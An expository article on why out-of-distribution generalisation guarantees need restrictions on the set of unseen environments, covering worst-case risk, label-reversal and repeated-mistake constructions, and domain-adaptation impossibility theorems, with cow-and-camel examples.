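# Why out-of-distribution generalisation needs restrictions on the set of unseen environments

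## Predictors, environments and worst-case risk

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to give correct answers on data of a different kind from the data it learned from. People use driving software in snow even though developers trained it mostly in fine weather, and they type slang into translation programs built from official documents. Before releasing such a system, developers would like a proof that its error rate will stay below some figure wherever people use it. No such proof is possible without restricting the set of environments it must cover, and much of the theory consists of proposed restrictions and arguments over what guarantees each one allows.

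The usual illustration is an image classifier that fails to recognise cows away from pasture. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-recognition service. The service returned "cow" with 99% confidence for cows on a pasture, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and not cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a thought experiment. A developer trains a neural network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. The network makes few errors on these photographs but fails on easy pictures of cows on sand. The developer discovers that it has been labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

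Something similar happens with real photographs. Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of new pictures from the ten camera sites used in training, and 41.04% of pictures from nine other sites in the same region with a similar mix of species. Newer models have the same weakness. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that a classifier built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, correctly labelled 84.77% of African wildlife pictures after training on African ones, but only 16.17% of American ones. Species also differ between the continents, so the change of scenery cannot be the only cause. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 questions about pictures in which some feature points to a wrong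 answer, as an open umbrella on a sunny day suggests rain. The best score was 37.9%, slightly below random guessing, although the same models answered between 64% and 85% of ordinary questions correctly. (The 124 questions all came from the mistakes of one model, GPT-4o, so the scores measure a particular weakness and not general ability.) In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), an unmodified model reported absent objects in 56–65% of test images that kept only their usual surroundings or cues.

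### The basic terms

In the cow and camel problem, an input is a photograph and its label is "cow" or "camel". A *predictor*, written $f$, is a fixed rule that assigns a label to every input. One example is the green rule, which answers "cow" if the background is green and "camel" otherwise. Another is the shape rule, which uses the animal's outline. A *learner* is a procedure that turns training data into a predictor.

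An *environment*, which many papers call a "domain", is a probability distribution over inputs and their correct labels. For photographs, it determines how often each kind appears and which label goes with it. In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) imagines two training environments, with 80% of the cows on pasture in one and 90% in the other, as might happen with photographs from two countries.

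To score a predictor one needs a loss, a number for how bad a given mistake is. The simplest choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Other choices make sense where mistakes differ in cost: Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a textbook, has a fire alarm for which a missed fire costs 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm 2,000. The *risk* of a predictor in an environment $e$ is its average loss there,

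$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\,],$$

where $X^e$ is a random input from the environment, $Y^e$ its correct label and $\ell$ the loss. With right-or-wrong scoring the risk is simply the error rate. Suppose that camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. The green rule then has a risk of 0.2 in Arjovsky's first environment and 0.1 in the second, and it would have a risk of 1 in an environment where every cow is on sand and every camel on grass. The shape rule has a risk of 0 in all three, provided the outlines are always visible.

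The *support* of an environment is the set of inputs it can produce with positive probability. Cows on sand are in the support of both training environments, since they make up a tenth of the cows in one and a fifth in the other. Cows in snow are outside both supports if the training source never yields any. For continuous inputs, where each exact value has probability zero, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which an input is in the support if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability.

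Where correct labels are not random, a *labelling function* gives the correct label of each input, including inputs that no training environment produces. This is a fair description of clear photographs of cows and camels. But if half of the photographs that look exactly like a certain grey silhouette at dusk show cows and half show camels, the label is random even given the whole picture. A labelling function is the special case in which, for each input, all the probability falls on one label. The *hypothesis class* is the set of labelling functions that the learner treats as possible. For example, a learner might consider only rules that depend on the outline of the largest object in the frame. This excludes the green rule, but it also excludes the correct labelling function if some photographs show a small camel in front of a large rock.

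$P$ denotes the training distribution and $Q$ the test distribution. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes while the correct label of each input stays the same: $p(x) \neq q(x)$, but $p(y \mid x) = q(y \mid x)$. A move from pastures to beaches is an example, since a photograph of a cow on sand deserves the label "cow" under both distributions. The move can change how the label relates to the background alone, because a green background made "cow" likely under $P$ and may not under $Q$, but the relation between the label and the whole photograph stays the same. That relation would change if the client decided that yaks now count as cows, and Chen and Xia call this kind of change concept shift.

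They also point out that the training distribution does not determine $p(y \mid x)$ outside the support of $P$, a difficulty the definitions tend to obscure. So no number of training photographs can establish that labels "stay the same" for cows in snow. For such inputs, covariate shift is an assumption about the world that must come from somewhere other than the training data.

The cow example is mild in this respect. Arjovsky notes that with unlimited photographs from either training environment, a learner that minimises its error would use shape, because shape is always right and the green background is right only 80% or 90% of the time. The training data includes cows on sand, which count against the green rule. A real network goes wrong because it is trained on a limited number of them and has more adjustable parameters than training photographs.

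### What the ordinary guarantee covers

Statistical learning theory offers proofs about error on new data that rest on few assumptions. In the framework that *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes, a single unknown distribution governs both the inputs and how they are labelled, and the theory assumes nothing about the shape of that distribution.

Take one predictor, chosen before anyone looks at the data, and $n$ photographs drawn independently from $P$. With right-or-wrong scoring, each photograph is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability $R^P(f)$. The share of errors in the sample, $\hat{R}(f)$, is therefore an estimate of the coin's bias, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, limits how far off it can be. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

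$$R^P(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A learner uses the data to pick a predictor that happens to do well on them, so the sample error is too low. If it picks from a list of $M$ predictors, we allow each a failure probability of $\delta/M$, so that the chance of a misleading sample for any of them is at most $\delta$. The formula changes only in that $\ln(M/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$, so the margin grows slowly with $M$. With 10,000 photographs and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points for a single predictor and about 2.9 for a choice among a million.

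The steps so far concern $R^P(f)$. The last step is to treat this as the error rate to expect in use, which assumes that new photographs also come from $P$. Seldin explains this assumption by saying that any new example could just as well have been one of the training examples. If the test distribution is $Q$, only this last step fails. The inequality still bounds $R^P(f)$, but the user wants a bound on $R^Q(f)$, and nothing in the derivation connects the two. Seldin's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and applied to Twitter. Sometimes the predictor itself causes the change, as when engineers use forecasts of network congestion to reroute traffic and so make the forecasts wrong.

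(The independence of the training examples is a separate assumption, and it can fail on its own. Wildlife cameras shoot in bursts, and a hundred near-copies of one coyote are worth much less than a hundred coyotes. Beery and colleagues kept each burst from straddling the training and validation sets for that reason or one close to it.)

Generalisation from $P$ to fresh data from $P$ is *in-distribution*, and generalisation to any other distribution $Q$, however close to $P$, is *out-of-distribution*. In Arjovsky's example, a translation program is trained on United Nations documents. Translating new United Nations documents is an in-distribution problem, but translating ordinary users' text, with its shorter sentences or different word frequencies, is an out-of-distribution one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that what the classical theory calls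 generalisation is what most scientists would call interpolation. They have in mind cases such as a model that fits its training sums of five-digit numbers perfectly but fails on six-digit numbers.

### The worst case over an admissible set

Someone who does not know which environment a predictor will meet may still be able to say which ones it could meet. Those environments form the *admissible set*, which the literature writes $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. The *worst-case risk* of a predictor is the highest risk that it has in any of them:

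$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

Arjovsky took this measure from work on distributional robustness, and it is still the usual one. *HYPO* (Bai, Ming and colleagues, 2024) and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) both state the problem as finding the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk, given data from only some of the environments. In the cows and camels example, Arjovsky lets the admissible set contain photographs of the two animals on beaches or grass in any proportion. The worst-case risk is then 1 for the green rule, however well it did in training, and 0 for the shape rule.

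The maximum in the formula may not exist, because an infinite set of numbers need not have a largest member. For example, if the share of cows and camels on the "wrong" background can take any value below 100%, the risk of the green rule can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) explicitly requires the maximum to exist. Without that condition, one can read "max" as the least upper bound, which makes little substantive difference.

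Worst-case risk takes a maximum over environments, not an average, mainly because an average needs weights, which are unknown. An average can also hide a severe failure in one environment. A predictor that errs on 1% of inputs in 99 environments and on every input in the hundredth has an equally weighted average risk of about 2%. A bound on the maximum holds for every admissible environment.

Arjovsky has two reservations about this. The first is that if we have real prior knowledge of which test environments are likely, averaging the risk with those probabilities as weights "would make perfect sense". In practice, though, such knowledge seldom comes as a probability distribution over environments, and when it does, the calculations are often intractable. The second is that some environments are harder or noisier than others, and the worst of them can determine the maximum regardless of how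 a predictor does elsewhere. For example, if one camera in the admissible set has a lens so fogged that every picture is the same grey blank, and half its pictures are of cows and half of camels, every predictor has a risk of 0.5 there. A predictor that errs on 1% of pictures from every other camera then has the same worst-case risk as one that errs on 30% of them, though the first is clearly better. One remedy is to also require that no other predictor does better in some environment without doing worse in another. Another, which Arjovsky discusses as a training method, is to subtract from each environment's risk a baseline for how hard that environment is. He still uses the plain maximum because it is the simplest quantity that captures the problem in most of the cases he had met.

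Worst-case risk depends on which environments are in the admissible set. A *restriction* specifies which environments belong to that set before anyone sees the test data. For example, "Every background is grass or sand, and every photograph keeps its correct label" excludes environments with snow or incorrect labels, but allows one where all the cows are on the beach. If someone could change the set after seeing the test data, they could remove any environment in which the predictor had failed, and the resulting bound would be worthless as a forecast.

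A set that includes the training environments may also contain environments that have nothing to do with them, so requiring their inclusion is not enough. According to Arjovsky, a useful assumption should hold at least approximately in real problems and, where it does, should allow some algorithm to generalise better. These requirements conflict, because a very strong restriction gives good theorems about situations that never arise, while a very weak one holds almost everywhere but does not improve generalisation. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) calls the task "clearly impossible" without any assumption about how $P$ and $Q$ are related. The reason is that for any predictor, one can construct an environment in which nearly all of its answers are wrong.

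## How one environment can make any predictor fail

Papers on out-of-distribution generalisation usually treat the need to restrict the unseen environments as obvious and give it a sentence. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, do so before proposing their own restrictions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, add that nobody can characterise the unseen environments without prior knowledge or structural assumptions. This is true, but it does not rule out a cautious predictor that does tolerably well in every environment. One can prove that no deterministic predictor does, and that the best a randomised one can do is guess.

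### Reversing the labels

Take a deterministic predictor $f$ that answers "cow" or "camel" for every photograph, and take any distribution of photographs, for instance the one in the training data. Now define an environment $Q_f$ with the same photographs in the same proportions, in which the correct label is always the one that $f$ does not give. Where $f$ answers "cow" the label is "camel", and the other way round. Then $f$ is wrong on every photograph:

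$$R^{Q_f}(f) = \Pr[f(X) \neq Y] = 1.$$

If the admissible set contains every environment, it contains $Q_f$, so the worst-case risk of $f$ is 1. With more than two labels, the same argument works if $Q_f$ assigns each $x$ any label other than $f(x)$.

Nothing in the proof depends on how $f$ works. It could be the green rule, a network with a trillion parameters, a majority vote among a hundred networks, or a zoologist's printed identification key. Nor does a good record in training help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, writes the risk in the test environment as

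$$R^Q(f) = R^P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f),$$

where $\Delta$ is the price of changing distributions. In the reversed environment $\Delta$ equals $1 - R^P(f)$, so the predictors that did best in training pay the most. A predictor with 1% error in training pays 0.99, and one that was no better than a coin pays 0.5.

Requiring the test distribution to overlap with the training distribution helps very little unless the requirement also specifies how much. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the test photographs comes from $P$ with the usual labels, and the rest from $Q_f$. The risk is then $(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon R^P(f)$, which is at least $1-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $f$ still errs on at least 99% of the test photographs.

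The same construction works against a predictor that keeps adjusting as it goes. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considers computer programs that predict the next symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones from all the symbols so far. For any such program, we can build a sequence one symbol at a time by running the program on the symbols so far (none at first) and adding the opposite of its prediction. The program is then wrong at every step, even though it can use all its earlier mistakes to make each prediction.

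Legg also shows that the shortest program for this sequence is longer than the shortest program for the predictor by at most a constant, because generating the sequence takes only the predictor's code and a few fixed instructions for inverting its answers. This limits the benefit of admitting only simple environments. Legg proves that a predictor that eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits must itself take roughly $n$ bits or more to write down.

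### Guessing, and losses without a ceiling

A randomised predictor is harder to defeat, because the correct label cannot depend on a coin that has yet to land. Suppose that on input $x$ the predictor gives label $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$, and that there are $k$ labels. The $k$ probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest of them is at most $1/k$. Let the correct label of each input be the one that the predictor is least likely to give. The predictor is then right with probability at most $1/k$, and

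$$R^{Q}(f) \ge 1 - \frac{1}{k},$$

which is 1/2 for two labels and 0.9 for ten. Legg uses this step for sequences too. A program can simulate a randomised predictor often enough to estimate which symbol it is less likely to give next, and can write down that symbol. The predictor then does not do significantly better than coin tossing.

The bound is exact, since a predictor that picks each label with probability $1/k$ has a risk of $1 - 1/k$ in every environment. Any other predictor gives some label a probability below $1/k$ on some input, so its risk exceeds $1 - 1/k$ in an environment that contains only that input with that label. Uniform guessing, which ignores the input, is therefore the only predictor that minimises worst-case risk over all environments.

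With numerical labels, the risk may have no upper limit. If a predictor $f$ estimates the weight of the cow and the loss is the squared error, an environment where the correct weight is $f(x) + c$ gives a risk of $c^2$, and $c$ can be arbitrarily large. A known range for the labels limits the loss. For example, if labels and answers must lie between 0 and 1, the farther end of the range is at least 1/2 away from any answer, so the worst-case squared loss is at least 1/4. A predictor that always answers 1/2 attains this bound.

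Losses can also grow without limit inside a much smaller family of environments. In one example of Arjovsky's, the first input $X_1$ is a standard Gaussian, the label $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise, and the second input $X_2$ is $\beta Y$ plus noise, with both noises of variance 1. The environments differ only in the number $\beta$. A predictor that outputs $X_1$ has a mean squared error of 1 in every environment. When $\beta$ is 10, the best predictor relies almost entirely on $X_2$ and has an error of about 0.01. When $\beta$ is −200, that same predictor has an error of about 865, which grows without limit as $\beta$ moves further from zero.

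### Repeating one mistake

Even if every label must be correct, one environment can make any imperfect predictor fail. The reversed environment $Q_f$ may seem unfair because it labels photographs of cows "camel". We can forbid this by allowing only covariate shift, in which every photograph keeps its correct label. This excludes $Q_f$ unless $f$ is wrong on every input. But if $f$ is wrong on even a single input $x_0$, its risk is 1 in the environment that always produces $x_0$ with its correct label.

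Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond Perturbations* that whoever chooses the test inputs needs to find only one mistake and can then repeat it. Suppose a classifier makes 10 mistakes on 10,000 test photographs, an error rate of 0.1%. On a new test set of 10,000 copies of one of those ten photographs, its error rate is 100%. A milder change, adding 9,990 copies of that photograph to the original test set, still gives 10,000 mistakes in 19,990 items, or about 50%.

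Every photograph in these new sets was already in the old one, so unfamiliar inputs do not cause the failure. The same holds for distributions. Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which $f$ errs, and suppose that $P$ gives $A$ a probability of 0.001. If $Q$ is $P$ conditioned on $A$, then $f$ is always wrong under $Q$, even though every input in the support of $Q$ is also in the support of $P$. The inputs in $A$ are a thousand times as frequent under $Q$ as under $P$.

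Goldwasser and colleagues tried this on handwritten lower-case letters. They trained a classifier, picked out the test letters it misread, and repeated them many times in the test set to mimic a spammer. Letting the classifier decline to answer does not help if it chooses which letters to decline without looking at the test set. Spammers who post explicit images have an obvious reason to reuse whatever gets past a filter. They don't need subtle tricks either. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study of real cases in which spammers did things like laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture.

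Similar inputs can also recur without a spammer sending them. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a system that learned to detect abnormal lung scans from scans made before 2019. Such a system may miss the signs of COVID-19, and during an epidemic a hospital receives many similar scans. A kind of error that would have been rare in the old data can then affect a large share of new cases.

Ye and colleagues give an example adapted from a standard test with coloured handwritten digits. In all the training environments, every 0 has a red background and every 1 a blue one. In the unseen environments, the colours are swapped. A predictor that uses colour is always right in the training environments and always wrong in the unseen ones, although no digit's label has changed. Ye and colleagues point out that the training data don't determine whether the task is to tell the digits apart or the colours.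 If it were the colours, a predictor that uses shape would fail instead.

When the correct labels are fixed and every mix of inputs is allowed, a deterministic predictor's worst-case risk is 0 if it is right on every possible input and 1 otherwise. A predictor with one error among a billion possible photographs therefore has the same worst-case risk as one that is always wrong. For a randomised predictor, the worst-case risk is its highest chance of error on any single input. This leads to the absurd result that tossing a coin for every photograph, which has a worst-case risk of 1/2, beats a deterministic classifier that is right 99.9% of the time.

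Label reversal makes every deterministic predictor fail, while repetition makes all of them fail except the correct labelling function. A developer with a finite number of labelled photographs has no general way of knowing that their predictor is that function.

### Why the worst case cannot rank predictors

If all environments are admissible, the green rule, the shape rule and the rule that answers "cow" to everything have the same worst-case risk of 1. The shape rule had a lower worst-case risk than the green rule earlier only because every photograph in the admissible set had its ordinary label. If we add an environment where every label is the opposite of the shape rule's answer, the two rules again have the same worst-case risk.

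One could subtract a baseline for each environment's difficulty, as with the fogged camera. If the baseline is the lowest achievable risk, the criterion becomes the largest excess risk,

$$\max_{e} \left[ R^e(f) - \min_{g} R^e(g) \right],$$

where $g$ ranges over all predictors. But the reversed environment contains no noise. The predictor that always gives the opposite answer to $f$ is perfect in it, so the minimum is 0, the excess risk of $f$ is 1, and all deterministic predictors tie as before. For squared loss, one baseline that Arjovsky mentions is the variance of the labels in each environment. That fails as well. In the environment where every label is $f(x) + c$, the labels have the same variance whatever $c$ is, while the risk is $c^2$.

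A comparison with the worst plausible predictor, instead of the best, does survive. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, want diagnostic tools developed at well-funded hospitals to work for rural populations from which there are no data. They accept that no useful bound on the error is always possible there. Instead they start from a hypothesis class and discard every hypothesis whose error exceeds a threshold $\beta$ at any of the observed hospitals. Call the surviving set $F_\beta$. The learner must then produce a predictor $\hat f$ that satisfies

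$$R^Q(\hat f) \le \max_{g \in F_\beta} R^Q(g) + \varepsilon$$

for every target $Q$ whatsoever, where $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance.

Label reversal cannot break this guarantee. If $\hat f$ is one of the surviving hypotheses, then in the environment that reverses its answers, both sides of the inequality are at least 1 and the inequality holds. But the right-hand side is unknown. As Dwork and colleagues note, the guarantee becomes vacuous if any surviving hypothesis does badly on the target, and data from the observed hospitals cannot establish whether one does. The inequality is a sensible standard for judging learners, since meeting it requires them to use all the evidence they have, but a rural clinic could not use it to work out a predictor's error rate.

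### Every predictor has a bad environment, but no environment defeats every predictor

The label-reversal argument depends on choosing the environment after the predictor. Every deterministic predictor is always wrong in some environment, but there is no environment in which every predictor is always wrong. The table shows this for two photographs, A and B, each appearing half the time. The rows list the four possible predictors, the columns list the four possible labellings, and the entries are risks.

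| Predictor's answers for A, B | Correct: cow, cow | Correct: cow, camel | Correct: camel, cow | Correct: camel, camel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow, cow | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| cow, camel | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| camel, cow | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| camel, camel | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Every row contains a 1, so each predictor has an environment that defeats it completely. Every column contains a 0, so each environment has a predictor that is perfect in it. In symbols, the smallest row maximum is 1 and the largest column minimum is 0:

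$$\min_f \max_e R^e(f) = 1, \qquad \max_e \min_f R^e(f) = 0.$$

The developer must choose a predictor before knowing which environment it will be used in. If the developer knew the environment in advance, they could choose a predictor suited to it.

Legg proves that every predictor has a computable sequence on which it is always wrong, and that every computable sequence has a predictor that is always right. The second result is almost trivial, because a program that generates the sequence can predict it by counting the symbols so far and outputting the next one. Such a program is useless for any other purpose, so knowing that a perfect predictor exists is little help.

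*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) gives a less artificial case, for one method of training a network's internal representation of its inputs. A representation that records only a feature of the surroundings can come arbitrarily close to the best possible value of the training objective, and a classifier that uses it makes few errors in the training environments. This classifier's error in any environment is exactly the probability that the feature disagrees with the label there, so it is 1 where the two always disagree. In this model, if the training data cover all inputs, a representation that reaches the optimum exactly allows a classifier that makes no errors even in that environment.

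If a fair coin decides every label in an environment, every predictor has a risk of 1/2 there. With $k$ equally likely labels, the risk is $1 - 1/k$. No environment can give every predictor a higher risk than that, because guessing uniformly at random has a risk of $1 - 1/k$ in every environment.

### What the argument rules out

Because of this argument, nobody can prove that a given deterministic predictor has a risk below some figure less than 1 in every environment, or that a randomised one has a risk below $1 - 1/k$ in every environment. A proof for a smaller set of environments is still possible. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the guarantees of worst-case methods in general hold only within the space of environments that someone specified beforehand. A developer can also still measure the risk in a particular environment $Q$. With enough labelled photographs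 drawn independently from $Q$, Hoeffding's inequality bounds $R^Q(f)$ for a fixed predictor just as it bounded $R^P(f)$, though the developer then has data from the environment that was supposed to be unseen.

The argument also does not rule out good performance in practice. It establishes that a bad environment exists, but not how often anyone will meet one. Whether it is reasonable to prepare for the worst when nobody is trying to cause it is a separate dispute. The lack of a guarantee is also weak evidence of failure. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) accepts that no guarantee is possible without some relation between the training and test distributions, and gives a toy example in which a single pixel flips between the two. Generalising across that change is intuitively easy, yet well-known bounds based on how well a hypothesis class can distinguish the two distributions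 may become vacuous.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) analyses learned predictors that approximate an ideal Bayesian one. Its guarantee for a single environment contains an unavoidable worst-case term, which can be much larger than the other terms when the ideal predictor gave that environment little prior weight. The paper contrasts this pessimistic guarantee with the strong results of large language models on a wide range of tasks, and notes that tests usually add up performance over many tasks while the guarantee treats each environment separately. The guarantee and the test results are compatible because a high average can hide a few tasks on which a model is nearly always wrong.

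So far, the predictor has been fixed before the environment is chosen. A developer might still hope that a learner with enough training data would find one of the rare predictors that are right in every environment.

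## Why more training data does not help

Training data can help a learner choose between two predictors only if the data would differ depending on which one is right. Suppose a client wants a program that answers "cow" or "not cow". The client supplies labelled photographs of cattle, camels and horses, but none of yaks, and then uses the program in a valley where every animal is a yak. The training data are the same whether or not the client counts yaks as cows, so the learner returns the same predictor in either case. If that predictor calls 30% of the yaks cows, its error rate is 0.7 if the client counts yaks as cows and 0.3 otherwise. Even a million more photographs from the same source would not help the learner choose, because none would show a yak.

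*From Approximation to Emergence* puts the argument in general form. Let $A$ be a set of inputs that never occur in training but do occur in the test, so that $P(A) = 0$ and $Q(A) > 0$. Let $g$ and $g'$ be two labelling functions that agree outside $A$ and give opposite labels everywhere on $A$. Training data cannot distinguish them. With two possible labels, any answer that $f$ gives on $A$ is wrong under exactly one of the two functions. Write $R_g^Q(f)$ for the risk of $f$ when $g$ gives the correct labels. Then

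$$R_g^Q(f) + R_{g'}^Q(f) \ge Q(A),$$

and at least one of the two risks is $Q(A)/2$ or more. If all test inputs lie in $A$, the two risks sum to exactly 1 and one of them is at least 1/2. Randomising does not change the sum, because the probabilities of the two answers on each input add up to 1.

The two worlds here can be specified before anyone chooses a learner, unlike the label-reversal environment, which had to be built to defeat one particular predictor. If a fair coin picks the world and all test inputs lie in $A$, every learner has an expected risk of exactly 1/2.

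Even with infinitely many labelled training examples and infinitely many unlabelled test inputs, a learner would know only the training and test input distributions and the correct label of every input in the support of the training distribution $P$ (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025, *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*). No amount of such data can distinguish two worlds that agree on all of this.

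### Interleaved points

Yaks look different from cattle, but a learner can also fail when the test inputs closely resemble the training inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the two are almost impossible to tell apart statistically. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, with $n$ test points alternating with $n$ training points, starting with a test point. Each environment draws uniformly from its own $n$ points. Every training point has the label 0 and every test point the label 1. The learner considers only threshold rules, which answer 1 below some number $t$ and 0 from $t$ upwards.

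For $n = 4$, the line looks like this:

| Order on the line | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | test | training | test | training | test | training | test | training |
| Correct label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer if $t$ lies between the 1st and 2nd points | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold rule with no training error must output 0 at the first training point, and therefore at every later point. So it is wrong on every test point except possibly the first, or at least $n-1$ of the $n$ test points.

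Yet the two sets of inputs are very similar. Because the points alternate, an interval that contains $k$ training points contains $k-1$, $k$ or $k+1$ test points, so its probability differs by at most $1/n$ between the two environments. Intervals are the relevant sets because two threshold rules disagree exactly on the interval between their thresholds. When $n$ is 1,000, no interval's probability differs by more than 0.001, yet a rule that fits the training data perfectly is wrong on at least 999 of the 1,000 test points. Increasing $n$ makes the environments more alike and the test error higher. Drawing more training data does not help either, because 10,000 random draws will very probably include all 1,000 training points, and further draws only repeat them.

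Covariate shift holds in this example because no input occurs in both environments, so none changes its label. Each environment has a perfect threshold rule, $t = 0$ for training and $t = 1$ for the test, but no single threshold does well in both. A threshold just after the $k$th test point misclassifies $k-1$ training points and $n-k$ test points, so its two error rates sum to $1 - 1/n$, and no other threshold has a lower sum.

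### Two impossibility theorems

The example defeats learners that return a threshold rule with no training error. A learner free to return any rule could avoid all mistakes by answering 0 at the training points and 1 everywhere else. To cover such learners, Ben-David and colleagues add a second world in which the test points are also labelled 0, so this learner gets every test point wrong. The training data and unlabelled test inputs are identical in the two worlds, so any learner's test errors in the two worlds sum to 1.

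Their theorems concern three conditions that researchers had used to justify learning in one environment for use in another:

- covariate shift, under which every input keeps its correct label;
- similar inputs, meaning that any two rules in the hypothesis class disagree about equally often under $P$ and under $Q$;
- a shared good rule, meaning that some rule in the class has a low error in both environments.

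The learner receives a labelled sample from $P$ and an unlabelled sample of test inputs from $Q$, each of any size. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift and similar inputs together are not enough. However similar the inputs are required to be, there are a training distribution and a distribution of test inputs such that, for every learner and every pair of sample sizes, some labelling of the test inputs meets both conditions but gives the learner a test error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The proof covers any hypothesis class that is small relative to the number of possible inputs. In a second theorem, they prove the same for covariate shift and a shared good rule, for threshold rules and classes with a similar structure.

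The probability of 1/2 comes from a counting argument. For each pair of samples the learner might receive, its test errors in the two worlds sum to 1, so at least one of them is at least 1/2. We can therefore divide the possible pairs into two groups by assigning each pair to a world where the error is at least 1/2. Each pair is equally likely in both worlds, because the worlds differ only in labels that the learner never sees. One of the groups must have a probability of at least 1/2, and the theorem uses the labelling from that group's world. Only this choice of labelling depends on the learner.

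Similar inputs and a shared good rule, the pair that omits covariate shift, do give a bound on the test error, even for a learner that only minimises its training error. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" here, since it cannot replace either of the other conditions and adds nothing once both hold.

Covariate shift is strong enough to rule out the reversed environment, but it relates the labels in the two environments only for inputs that occur in both. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input will hardly ever appear in both samples, and if the samples share no input, any labels are consistent with covariate shift. For example, no photograph taken on a beach matches a pasture photograph pixel for pixel. A learner that assumes only that each photograph keeps its label therefore can't infer anything about beach photographs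 from pasture photographs without a further assumption about how the labels of different photographs are related.

### Reweighting the training data

A common way to use unlabelled test inputs is to reweight the training data, giving more weight to the kinds of input that appear often at test time. A developer who expects mostly beaches would give extra weight to the few beach photographs in the training set. Ben-David and colleagues describe two problems in which this reweighting has opposite effects.

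In both problems the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. The original has an adjustable width, set here to 0.1. The test inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Without reweighting, the best threshold rule predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above. It is wrong only between 0.9 and 1, on a tenth of the training inputs, while predicting 1 everywhere would be wrong on a fifth. With reweighting, only the training examples between 0.9 and 1 count. They all have the label 1, so given enough data the learner predicts 1 on practically the whole test region.

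The two problems differ only in the correct labels of the test inputs, which are all 1 in the first problem and all 0 in the second. The test errors are as follows:

| Correct label of the test inputs | Without reweighting | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reweighting assumes covariate shift. It fails on the second problem because that assumption is false there, since inputs between 0.9 and 1 have the label 1 in training and 0 in the test. A developer deciding whether to use reweighting can't tell from the data whether the assumption holds, because the labelled training data and the unlabelled test inputs are the same in both problems.

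The defence also fails if we change the example slightly, so that training points and test points alternate as before within the region from 0.9 to 1, and no input occurs in both environments. Covariate shift now holds in both problems, but reweighting still succeeds in one and fails in the other. Each problem also has a shared good rule. In the first, answering 1 everywhere errs on 20% of training inputs and no test inputs. In the second, the threshold at 0.7 errs on 10% of training inputs and no test inputs. Narrowing the intervals brings these errors as close to zero as one likes. Ben-David and colleagues prove the theorem about covariate shift and a shared good rule this way. Both problems still lack similar inputs, since the region from 0.9 to 1 holds a tenth of the training inputs and all of the test inputs.

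### When more data does help

More training data can help if the training distribution covers the inputs on which the remaining candidate rules disagree. Yang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a finite hypothesis class and a countable set of possible inputs. If every input has some positive probability in training, then for any fixed test distribution a finite sample is enough to make the test error small with high probability, whichever rule in the class is correct. Without full coverage, an infinite variety of training inputs may not be enough. For any class of three or more rules and any test distribution that gives every input positive probability, they construct a training distribution with infinitely many possible inputs under which every learner fails for some rule in the class. Its test error exceeds a fixed positive level with probability at least 1/2, at every sample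 size. (They also prove a related theorem about ways of splitting the inputs into a training part and a test part.)

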